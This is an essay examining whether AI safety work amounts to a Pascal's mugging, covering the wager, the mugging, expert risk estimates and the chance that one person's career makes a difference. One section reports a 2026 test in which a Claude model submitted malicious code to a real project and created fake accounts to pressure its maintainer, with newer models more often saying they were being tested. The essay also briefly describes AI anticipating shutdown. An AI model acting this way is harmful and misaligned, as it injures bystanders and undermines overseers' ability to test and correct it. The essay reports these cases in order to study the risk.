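# Rob Miles on whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging

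## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and the charge against AI safety

Rob Miles is a British science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, calls him the most popular teacher of the subject on YouTube. In his 2019 video, *Is AI Safety a Pascal's Mugging?*, Miles starts from the idea that a very unlikely event can still deserve attention if its consequences are big enough, and asks where the limit lies. Some critics think AI safety is beyond that limit because its supporters multiply a minute probability of disaster by astronomical stakes, a method that could justify almost anything. Miles answers that the probability is not minute, so the case for AI safety does not depend on that method.

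### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a driver can pay £3 for parking, or skip the payment and risk a one-in-ten chance of a £50 fine. Skipping costs £5 on average (0.1 × £50), so paying is the better choice, even though the driver would avoid a fine nine times out of ten. If the chance of a fine fell to one in a thousand, skipping would cost only 5 pence on average, and paying would make sense only if the fine were above £3,000.

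Philosophers usually replace money with utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This is sensible for everyday risks, and it explains why people buy insurance against fires they will probably never have. But under this rule, however small the probability gets, a large enough increase in the stakes makes up for it.

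### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) put this kind of reasoning to work on religion, in notes that appeared after his death as the *Pensées*. Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. He also thought that nobody could decline to bet, since everyone has to live either as a believer or not. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, a philosophical paper on the wager, gives its standard form, which in words is:

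| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | infinite reward | some finite value |
| **Wager against God** | some finite value | some finite value |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is *p* × ∞ plus a finite term, so it is infinite for any *p* above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. The wager therefore favours belief whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion.

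The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods. Several religions offer eternal bliss, some of them only to their own followers, and Denis Diderot remarked in the 18th century that an imam could reason the same way. If each of these religions has some chance of being true, then following any of them has infinite expected value, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* describes a further problem. Flipping a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin flip looks as good as the wager itself. Both problems arise because any chance of an infinite reward has the same infinite expected value, however small the chance.

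### Yudkowsky's mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, asked whether the problem would remain if the numbers were finite. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat has a fourth arrow, which makes it far larger still.

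Yudkowsky argued that, however absurd the mugger's story is, its probability cannot easily fall fast enough to offset the number of victims. He was using a formal theory of reasoning called Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the shortest computer program that describes it. The magic powers take a long program to describe, which lowers the probability a great deal, but the number of victims lowers it very little because it can be written in a few symbols. As an example, Yudkowsky suggested a fraction written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

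Rival possibilities also fail to defeat the mugger's threat, although they defeat the wager. Yudkowsky conceded that one can always invent another god, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and that infinite rewards are easy to treat as cancelling out. Finite quantities, however, cancel only if they match exactly. Paying the mugger might cause the victims' deaths, but unless that is exactly as probable as his story, the difference in probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else the agent cares about.

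Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and he left the puzzle open. He worried that a computer program that strictly calculates expected utility would lack the human instinct to dismiss the mugger, and that somebody might try the trick on it as a joke. So the mugging began as a problem about how to build an AI, some years before critics used it against people who worry about AI.

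### Bostrom's dialogue

The version that most people now cite is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with double its contents, then with ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at those odds would double Pascal's money in expectation.

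Pascal can reasonably answer that his estimate of one in a thousand was for a promise of 100 livres. His estimate for 20,000 livres is much lower because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. As long as his confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no larger promise will persuade him.

So the mugger changes his story and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives this one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely he is to have the powers and use them to honour any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He gives up his defence by naming a single probability for every possible promise, because the mugger can now raise the offer without lowering the odds.

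The rest is arithmetic. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

- expected reward: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days
- cost of the wallet: 1 happy day
- expected gain: 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

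He loses it because of the values he has stated. His utility function is unbounded, and doubling the number of happy days always doubles their value to him. If it had a ceiling at a million days' worth of happiness, a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of the best possible offer would be worth only a ten-billionth of a day to him, and he would refuse. He also rejects risk aversion, so a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁶ happy days is as good to him as one happy day for certain. Finally, he does not discount the future, so although the promised days would last about 2.7 quadrillion years, he values the last of them as much as tomorrow. At a discount of just 1% a year, an endless run of equally happy days would be worth only about a hundred years of present happiness.

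The mugger needs Pascal's utility to have no upper bound. He remarks that he does not strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion and discounting, though it makes things easier. He claims he can grant any finite amount of utility, so if Pascal discounted the future, he could pack more happiness into the first year.

Towards the end, Pascal confesses to doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The objections that defeated the wager therefore no longer work. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is now worth 49.5 days, which is worse than the 99 days from paying outright, so the options no longer tie. A rival mugger with an opposite offer would cancel this one only if the probability of his offer times its size were the same. To justify keeping the wallet, Pascal would have to dispute expected utility maximisation itself, the unbounded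 utility function or the probability he gave, and philosophers have tried all three.

### The charge against AI safety

Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, made the charge about as bluntly as anyone has. Dylan Evans, an author and company founder, granted that superintelligent machines might pose some danger, but thought other risks more pressing and more probable. On his account, people who worry about AI fall back on the argument that even a very low probability of extinction deserves some of humanity's brainpower. He called that a Pascal's mugging, and complained that the sums are easy to get right "if you invent billions of imaginary future people". Set out in premises, the charge runs:

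1. The probability that a given piece of AI safety work prevents an existential catastrophe is tiny. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.)
2. The work looks worthwhile only because its supporters multiply this tiny probability by an enormous value, such as the value of all future lives.
3. Anyone who accepts that reasoning must, to be consistent, also pay Pascal's mugger.
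4. Nobody should pay Pascal's mugger.
5. Therefore this reasoning gives no good ground for working on AI safety.

The conclusion is only about one argument for working on AI safety, and AI might be very dangerous even if that argument is bad. Evans also blamed the argument's popularity on narcissism and on the income it brings to those who make it. These motives might explain why people find the argument attractive, but they have no bearing on whether any of its premises is true.

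Premise 1 conflates two probabilities. One is the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if one does nothing about it, which for AI people often call p(doom). The other is the probability of making a difference, meaning that a given action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Evans mentioned both when he wrote of a small chance of unfriendly AI "or a small chance of preventing it". The two can differ greatly. If the baseline risk were 10%, one small donation might still have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the outcome.

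### The calculation behind the charge

Some advocates of AI safety work have used the reasoning in premise 2. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how to do the most good, and found that much of the talk was about AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints parts of his report. When Matthews asked why AI should come before global poverty, the common response was that "infinitesimally increasing the odds that 10^52 people in the future exist" saves far more lives than any work on poverty could. Matthews replied with his own version of the mugging, in which a wizard asks for ten dollars to cast a spell against human extinction. By the same logic, he argued, one ought to pay the wizard too.

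The figure of 10⁵² comes from Bostrom, who also wrote the dialogue. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he measured how bad an existential catastrophe would be by the number of future lives it would prevent. His cautious estimate assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each life lasts a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk by that much is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

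His larger estimate supposes that humanity spreads to other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Then the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom gave this estimate "a mere 1% chance of being correct" and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

- expected future lives: 0.01 × 10⁵² = 10⁵⁰
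- reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- expected lives saved: 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10³⁰

Bostrom described the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", a phrase Matthews quoted. That is 10²⁰ lives, one ten-billionth of what Bostrom's figures yield. The error understates his case but doesn't affect the argument.

The resemblance to the mugging is real. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10¹⁶, and a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ is ten thousand times smaller than that. In both calculations, only the size of the prize makes up for the tiny probability. A 2015 New Yorker profile made the likeness closer still by describing Bostrom as arguing that the tiniest step against extinction is "near-infinitely valuable", however improbable extinction may be. The Future of Life Institute's *From the New Yorker Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia* reproduces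 the passage.

Still, Bostrom claims less in this passage than the people Matthews met at the conference did. He is discussing existential risk in general, including asteroids as well as AI. He calculates what reducing that risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth, but does not estimate how much any project would reduce it. The argument becomes a Pascal's mugging when someone concedes that the work will almost certainly fail and then appeals to 10⁵² lives to justify it.

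Writers disagree about how many people in AI safety reason like that. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied to Matthews that the AI risk movement mostly agrees the argument is shaky, does not depend on it and seldom uses it. That is hard to reconcile with what Matthews heard at the conference, and Alexander also defended the arithmetic. Another reply, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, also held that nobody needs the mugging argument if the prospects of success are decent.

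The claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on the figures in Bostrom's paper, and someone could accept all of them and still think AI harmless. The claim is about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, so it would be just as true or false if humanity had only a century left. If the risk of extinction were one in ten, the expected number of deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive now would be 800 million, which people could find alarming without counting future generations.

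Matthews has since changed his mind about AI, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong to dismiss the concern. He cited the technology's progress and the forecasting record of the people he had doubted, and did not mention the 10⁵² future lives.

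## Miles's answer: the probability of catastrophe is not tiny

### The argument in the video

In the description of his video, Miles asks how unlikely an event can be before it stops deserving attention. People wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end safely, so improbability alone is no reason to ignore a danger. But there has to be a limit, because otherwise Pascal was right to give the mugger his wallet. Miles argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is well above that limit.

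This means he doesn't have to say where the limit is, which philosophers still disagree about. Suppose a cautious person ignores every probability below one in a million. They would ignore Pascal's one chance in 10¹⁶, but not a 10% risk of extinction, which is 100,000 times the cut-off.

Miles's argument, unlike Pascal's wager, depends on how big the probability is. It would fail if somebody showed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in a trillion, whereas no evidence against God's existence, short of proof, would change the wager's conclusion.

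AISafety.info, the question-and-answer site that Miles founded, gives the same answer. According to its article *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, people who argue for reducing the risk generally think disaster is "quite plausible, and maybe even probable", so they aren't asking anyone to overlook its improbability. It would be much less astonishing for humanity to be wiped out by a technology that is smarter than people, and that they are not sure how to control, than for a mugger to turn out to have magic powers.

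In a footnote, AISafety.info concedes that there might be some good reason, which it labels X, to think an AI catastrophe extremely improbable, and that a Pascalian argument might then be the only one left for caring about it. But it says critics should in that case be discussing X, and the comparison with Pascal adds nothing. This seems right, because anyone who calls AI safety a Pascal's mugging has already assumed that the probability is tiny, and that assumption needs an argument about AI. The site's own claim that catastrophe is "plausible" needs one too, since the word could mean almost anything.

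### Why Miles thinks the risk is substantial

Miles gave his reasons two years after the video, in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). He thinks a bad outcome will happen by default. An AI system may pursue goals that differ from its makers' goals, which matters little while the system is weak. His example is DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human. It can act only on the Go board, so a person who plays against it can lose only a game. A general system would act in the real world, which also contains its developers and its off switch. People normally turn off a program that misbehaves and change it, but a general system could anticipate that, much as a Go program anticipates its opponent's next move.

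Miles also made a weaker claim, which he thinks is enough on its own. He said that advanced AI will have a very large effect on the world, and that nobody has a strong technical argument that current methods will produce systems that reliably do what people want. He described AI safety as the work of producing such an argument.

The weaker claim makes it hard to be confident that the risk is minute. To put the risk at one in 10¹⁶, someone would have to be almost perfectly certain that AI will be safe, and that would take an extremely good argument. The claim still allows a wide range of estimates, since a person with no proof that AI will be safe could put the risk at 2% or at 60%.

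In a later interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Miles said that any probability of doom between 10% and 90% is defensible, and that people outside that range are overconfident. He also said that the exact figure matters less than people think. If engineers were arguing over whether a skyscraper had an 80% or a 3% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, nobody would tell them to build it and find out. For a bridge or a new aircraft, the only reasonable argument is about how many nines come after the decimal point in "99.9% safe". Engineers are expected to have a model in which the structure stands up, so that the remaining risk comes from mistakes in the model, but Miles sees no such model for advanced AI.

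The comparison is a good argument about how much risk people should accept, but it is weaker as evidence that the risk exists, because engineers know how skyscrapers fail from having built many, and nobody has built a superintelligence. Miles did not say how low the risk would have to be before most people could stop worrying. Shapira suggested that at one in 10,000, some people should work on the problem and the rest could get on with their lives.

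Most of Miles's uncertainty is about people. He is fairly confident that humanity will be fine if it makes all the right choices, and equally confident that it won't be if it ignores the problem. He has no idea which it will do, and he joked that his view of politics changes with his blood sugar. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Let the risk be 90% if humanity ignores the problem and 5% if it responds seriously:

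- one-in-five chance of a serious response: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 90% = 73%
- four-in-five chance of a serious response: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

Two people could agree about the technology and still give these different answers. For someone deciding whether to act, the baseline risk lies somewhere in between, because it depends on what everyone else will probably do. The forecast can also change the outcome. Miles pointed out that if everyone believed doom was 99% likely, they would do something about it and the true figure would be lower.

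### What other people estimate

Miles has spent his career warning about AI, so his estimate is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The blogger Ozy Brennan is more sceptical. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety, for a magazine article, how likely humanity is to go extinct within the next ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion (10²¹) but that the stakes made up for it.

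This was an informal poll of the people most likely to give high numbers. Brennan pointed out that people who find the evidence alarming take jobs in AI safety and the rest work on other things, and that a 50% chance of extinction can sound moderate to someone whose colleagues say 99%. But the charge of Pascal's mugging is about how these people reason, and the poll is still good evidence of that. They may be wrong about the risk, but they aren't relying on a tiny probability.

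If forced to guess, Brennan would put the probability of catastrophe at about 1%. Roughly the same share of people have coeliac disease, and nobody thinks testing for it takes exotic reasoning. Brennan also finds it telling that AI developers say their technology might kill everyone. People who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries do not say this about theirs, and the engineers who do say it work on things like nuclear bombs.

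Two larger studies asked people outside AI safety as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

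| Outcome | Who estimated it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
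| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |

The researchers' figures include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so they are not directly comparable with the forecasters' figures for extinction. Both studies are a few years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But even the lowest median, 0.38%, is about one in 260, which is 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger.

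Some experts have become less worried. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that his estimate of the probability of doom had fallen from 70-something percent in 2022 to under 5%. In the same interview he called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable", so he evidently doesn't count that as doom, although some of the researchers in the survey might have. Shapira complained about people who give even lower estimates, such as 2% or 0.1%, and singled out the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

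Even 0.1% would not be Pascalian by the standard that Gregory Lewis proposed in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* (2022). People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them, so Lewis argues that a risk at least that probable should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. A risk of 0.1% is a thousand times higher. This settles only the baseline risk, however, and a critic can accept it and still doubt that any one person's work has much chance of changing the outcome, an objection that comes up in the discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*

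### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Doctors know from counting cases that about 1% of people have coeliac disease, whereas Brennan's 1% is a guess. Many sceptics who call AI risk "Pascalian" are objecting to the lack of measurement, not the size of the number. They don't want governments to pass laws, or people to change careers, because of subjective beliefs with no track record. Pascal's wager needs no evidence about God, and they think the case for AI safety similarly moves from reasonable-sounding premises to a frightening conclusion without much data. Telling them the risk is really 10% doesn't help, because they will ask where the 10% came from.

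The survey of AI researchers gives them some support. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from loss of control of AI, but only 5% from AI advances in general. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a change of wording can apparently double the answer.

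That is a good reason not to take the difference between 5% and 10% seriously, but it isn't a reason to think the true figure is one in a quadrillion. If the estimates are worthless, nobody knows how high the risk is, and a critic who says it is tiny is guessing too.

In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the creator of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, imagines a stranded alien who asks for $20 to repair his spaceship and promises unlimited riches in return. The sensible reply is to ask for some evidence that he is an alien. Cohen is writing about people who believe that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon and that any work on AI brings it closer. He calls this "rank speculation" and thinks one could just as well guess that AI will bring utopia and people should hurry to build it, or that safety research can delay the disaster by centuries.

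This is the many-gods objection again, but it is weaker here. Following one god may mean offending another, whereas a good chance of utopia is compatible with a 10% chance of extinction. The chance of utopia might be a reason to build AI, but it would also be a reason to do so carefully. Cohen's other possibility, that safety research could delay disaster for centuries, is an argument for AI safety. He approves of researchers who build AI with a strong focus on safety. He objects to people who are certain of doom and want the work to stop, but Miles's range of 10% to 90% allows for a good outcome.

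A more serious version of the objection uses a track record instead of guesses. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people prepare properly, they will have heaven on earth; otherwise they will die or suffer something worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in AI safety have the same form. People have made many such claims and all have been wrong so far, so Briggs gives this one very little weight. Surveys of experts would do little to change that, because the experts on a prophecy tend to be the people who believe it.

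It is sensible to start from how often similar claims have come true, but it is hard to decide which claims are similar. A physicist who warned of atomic weapons in 1942, or a doctor who warned of a new virus in January 2020, was also predicting sudden and drastic change, and both would have been right. Briggs prefers a narrower group, claims that a godlike being is coming and will bring either paradise or ruin. But the arguments about AI concern machines that companies are trying to build, which people can examine in a way they can't examine a god.

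The record of past warnings is also hard to interpret. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. Miles's example is the millennium bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. Programmers fixed the critical systems in time, little went wrong, and many people now remember it as a false alarm.

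Even on Briggs's terms, the track record of failed prophecies can't make the probability tiny enough for a mugging. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures, it puts the chance of success next time at 1/(*n* + 2). A thousand failed prophecies would give the next one a chance of about one in a thousand. It would take about ten quadrillion to reach the one in 10¹⁶ that Pascal gave the mugger. This calculation assumes that a forecast about AI is no better founded than a prophecy.

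### What AI systems did in 2026

Cohen's request for evidence is fair, and by 2026 there was some. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

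So an AI system can do something that it is able to recognise as harmful. A sceptic can no longer call that worry pure speculation. Still, the testers had left internet access on and turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and bad code in one project is far from the end of humanity. When the institute tested newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

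The more surprising the incident would have been if AI were safe, the more it should raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a person thinks such behaviour is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe triple, so an estimate of 10% rises to 25% and one of 1% rises to about 3%. But the factor of three is also a judgement, and a sceptic might choose a number close to one. No single incident will bring Brennan and the most worried AI safety workers into agreement.

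There is also evidence against the view that the models of mid-2026 were about to destroy humanity. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was correct to claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Miles had complained in 2021 that nobody had a convincing technical argument that these systems were safe, and METR still had not seen one for Anthropic's models. METR's reassurance applies to the models of July 2026, and gets weaker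 as their successors become more capable.

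## Whether acting makes enough of a difference

### Thornley's coin

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to replies like Miles's. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for someone's wallet. The owner puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a "bajillion", but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When the owner complains that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

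Nobody should hand over a wallet for that reason. The 50% is the baseline risk, not the chance that paying will help. Paying changes the outcome only if the stranger has the power and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, which has a probability of half of one in a bajillion. The same reasoning applies without God, for example if a stranger in an alley offers to deflect an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

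In general:

probability of making a difference = baseline risk × probability that the action averts the catastrophe, if it would otherwise happen

If the baseline risk were one in a trillion, nobody's chance of averting the catastrophe could be higher than that. Miles's answer removes that obstacle but leaves open whether acting makes enough of a difference. Some people use his answer where this second question matters a great deal. For example, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a post for people deciding what to do with their lives, refers readers worried about Pascal's mugging to his video.

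Thornley doesn't think AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He thinks each reader's chance of averting catastrophe is high, or at least high enough, because the outcome is still undecided and almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. Those connections make influence possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. If a message had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being passed on at each of four steps, it would reach the leader one time in 100 million, and the leader's decision would still have to be the one that mattered. Even so, one in 100 million is 100 million times the probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

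On the forum LessWrong, a commenter defended the original reply. The commenter wrote that people who point to a high p(doom) are usually answering someone who accepts that society could reduce the risk but suspects that the danger is far-fetched. They are also usually discussing what a government or the world should do, rather than what one person should do. The exchange ended in agreement that a high baseline risk does answer the charge of Pascal's mugging when the question is about governments, because it is fairly uncontroversial that they could do something about AI if it is dangerous. The claim that one person could do something is much too doubtful to leave unstated. Miles's comparison with a skyscraper that might collapse is about what society should allow, so Thornley's objection barely weakens it.

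### A worked example

Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 10%, and the work of 10,000 people cuts it to 9%. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

- average share of the reduction: 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in a million
- expected lives saved per person: 8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000

This counts only people who are alive now. In Bostrom's version, Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise. The average worker's chance of making the difference in this example is ten billion times as high.

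The figures might be much too optimistic. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* warns that the more speculative a plan is, the more the best estimate of its value will predictably overstate it. If the 10,000 people achieved a hundredth as much, each one's share would be 1 in 100 million, or 80 lives. Those odds would still be far higher than the mugger's.

The average share also overstates what one more person would add. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, and suggested assuming that each doubling of effort removes a similar amount of risk. On that assumption, the 10,001st person would contribute about a ninth of the average, or roughly 1 in 9 million. If the most talented tenth of workers produce nine-tenths of the benefit, the rest also average about 1 in 9 million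 each. The post advises people who don't yet know which group they will be in to use the overall average, and to reconsider once they find out.

### The chance of making things worse

Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, but AI safety work could also raise the risk of catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this objection. The commenter added that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, and to disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the probability of causing a catastrophe as well as the probability of averting one.

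Another commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* listed ways this could happen. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and employers, which could give governments a false sense of safety. To advance their careers, they may also publish insights that would be safer kept private. Fixing small failures might remove warnings that would have prompted stronger precautions. Talk about the dangers of powerful AI may also encourage people to build it. The commenter quoted the grantmaker Alexander Berger, who reported the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that worry about AI risk helped create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse this view.

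To include this in the example, subtract the risk that the work adds from the risk that it removes:

| What the 10,000 people do to the risk | Net effect per person | Expected lives per person |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 percentage point | 1 in a million lower | 8,000 saved |
| Remove 0.01 points | 0.01 in a million lower | 80 saved |
| Remove 1 point and add 0.6 | 0.4 in a million lower | 3,200 saved |
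| Remove 1 point and add 1.2 | 0.2 in a million higher | 1,600 lost |

In the last case, bigger stakes make the work look worse, since there are more lives to lose. So an appeal to 10⁵² future people can't justify a project that may do more harm than good.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, accept that the uncertainties are severe but think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. The people who spend the money are trying to make AI safer, so it is fair to presume that the field as a whole is more likely to help than to backfire. That presumption is weaker for a particular job, such as one on the safety team of a company racing to build more powerful models.

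### Risks of one in a million

This report earlier used Gregory Lewis's threshold of one in a million to test the baseline risk. His examples in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* also help judge how small a difference is worth making.

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and review their plan for one in a briefing before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the briefing would probably handle a failure anyway, so a single briefing lowers the chance of a fatal crash by much less than one in a million. Most people would call the briefing good practice rather than a Pascal's mugging. Astronomers have also spent decades looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth, although the chance of a "planet killer" impact is between one in a million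 and one in 10 million per century.

Voting is the closest comparison because it directly concerns one person's chance of changing an outcome. By the estimate Lewis uses, the probability of casting the decisive vote is between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters. With more than 10 million voters, that is below one in a million. People who ignore chances that small could not justify voting by the good their vote might do if it decided the result.

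Robert Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours made a similar comparison in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person who devoted their life to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of succeeding only ten or a hundred times lower, or between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. People may doubt that campaigning is worth the effort, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

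The comparison with voting is imperfect. One of Thornley's readers objected that democracy works only if most people vote, so each voter helps to maintain it even when the result isn't close. AI safety research that fails may have no comparable benefit. It also takes up a career of decades, while voting takes about an hour.

We also have much better evidence about engines and elections than about AI. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth taking seriously if it comes from a well-tested model of asteroid impacts, and that the Pascalian probabilities are the ones people more or less make up. Lewis thought this was reasonable but preferred to account for it in the estimate itself. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish can lower the estimate by several orders of magnitude, and should then act on whatever is left. This seems better than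 a separate rule for poorly supported probabilities, because the sceptic has to say how much lower the true figure is likely to be.

### Choosing a career

Wiblin returned to the subject in 2015, with numbers that a person working on AI safety might believe:

- chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years: 10%
- chance that people can solve the safety problem by working harder and earlier: 30%
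- improvement from five suitable people working on it for their whole careers: 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points
- chance that the team makes the difference: 10% × 0.3% = 0.03%
- share per person: 0.03% ÷ 5 = 0.006%, or 60 in a million

He checked the third figure by noting that five people would increase the effort at the time by 20%. That implies a field of about 25 people, and it has grown a great deal since, so a newcomer today should expect to add less. His result is the chance of making a superintelligence much better aligned with human values, which averts a catastrophe only if the machine would otherwise have caused one. If it would have done so one time in five, the chance of averting a catastrophe would be 12 in a million.

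Wiblin was happy for critics to argue that his numbers were far too optimistic, or that nobody could tell whether early work would help or harm. He wanted them to make those arguments instead of dismissing the work as a Pascal's mugging, since his calculation doesn't depend on the benefit being enormous.

Others think odds like these are still too long. In another online discussion, a commenter estimated that almost anyone who works on AI safety reduces the risk by about 50 in a million or less. The commenter would not devote a lifetime to a religion for that chance of winning infinite bliss for others, and therefore thought an AI safety career "pretty Pascalian" too. A simple model gives about the same figure if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce and 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Under those assumptions, a newcomer cuts the risk by 49 in a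 million if the field has 350 people, and by less than 2 in a million if it has 10,000.

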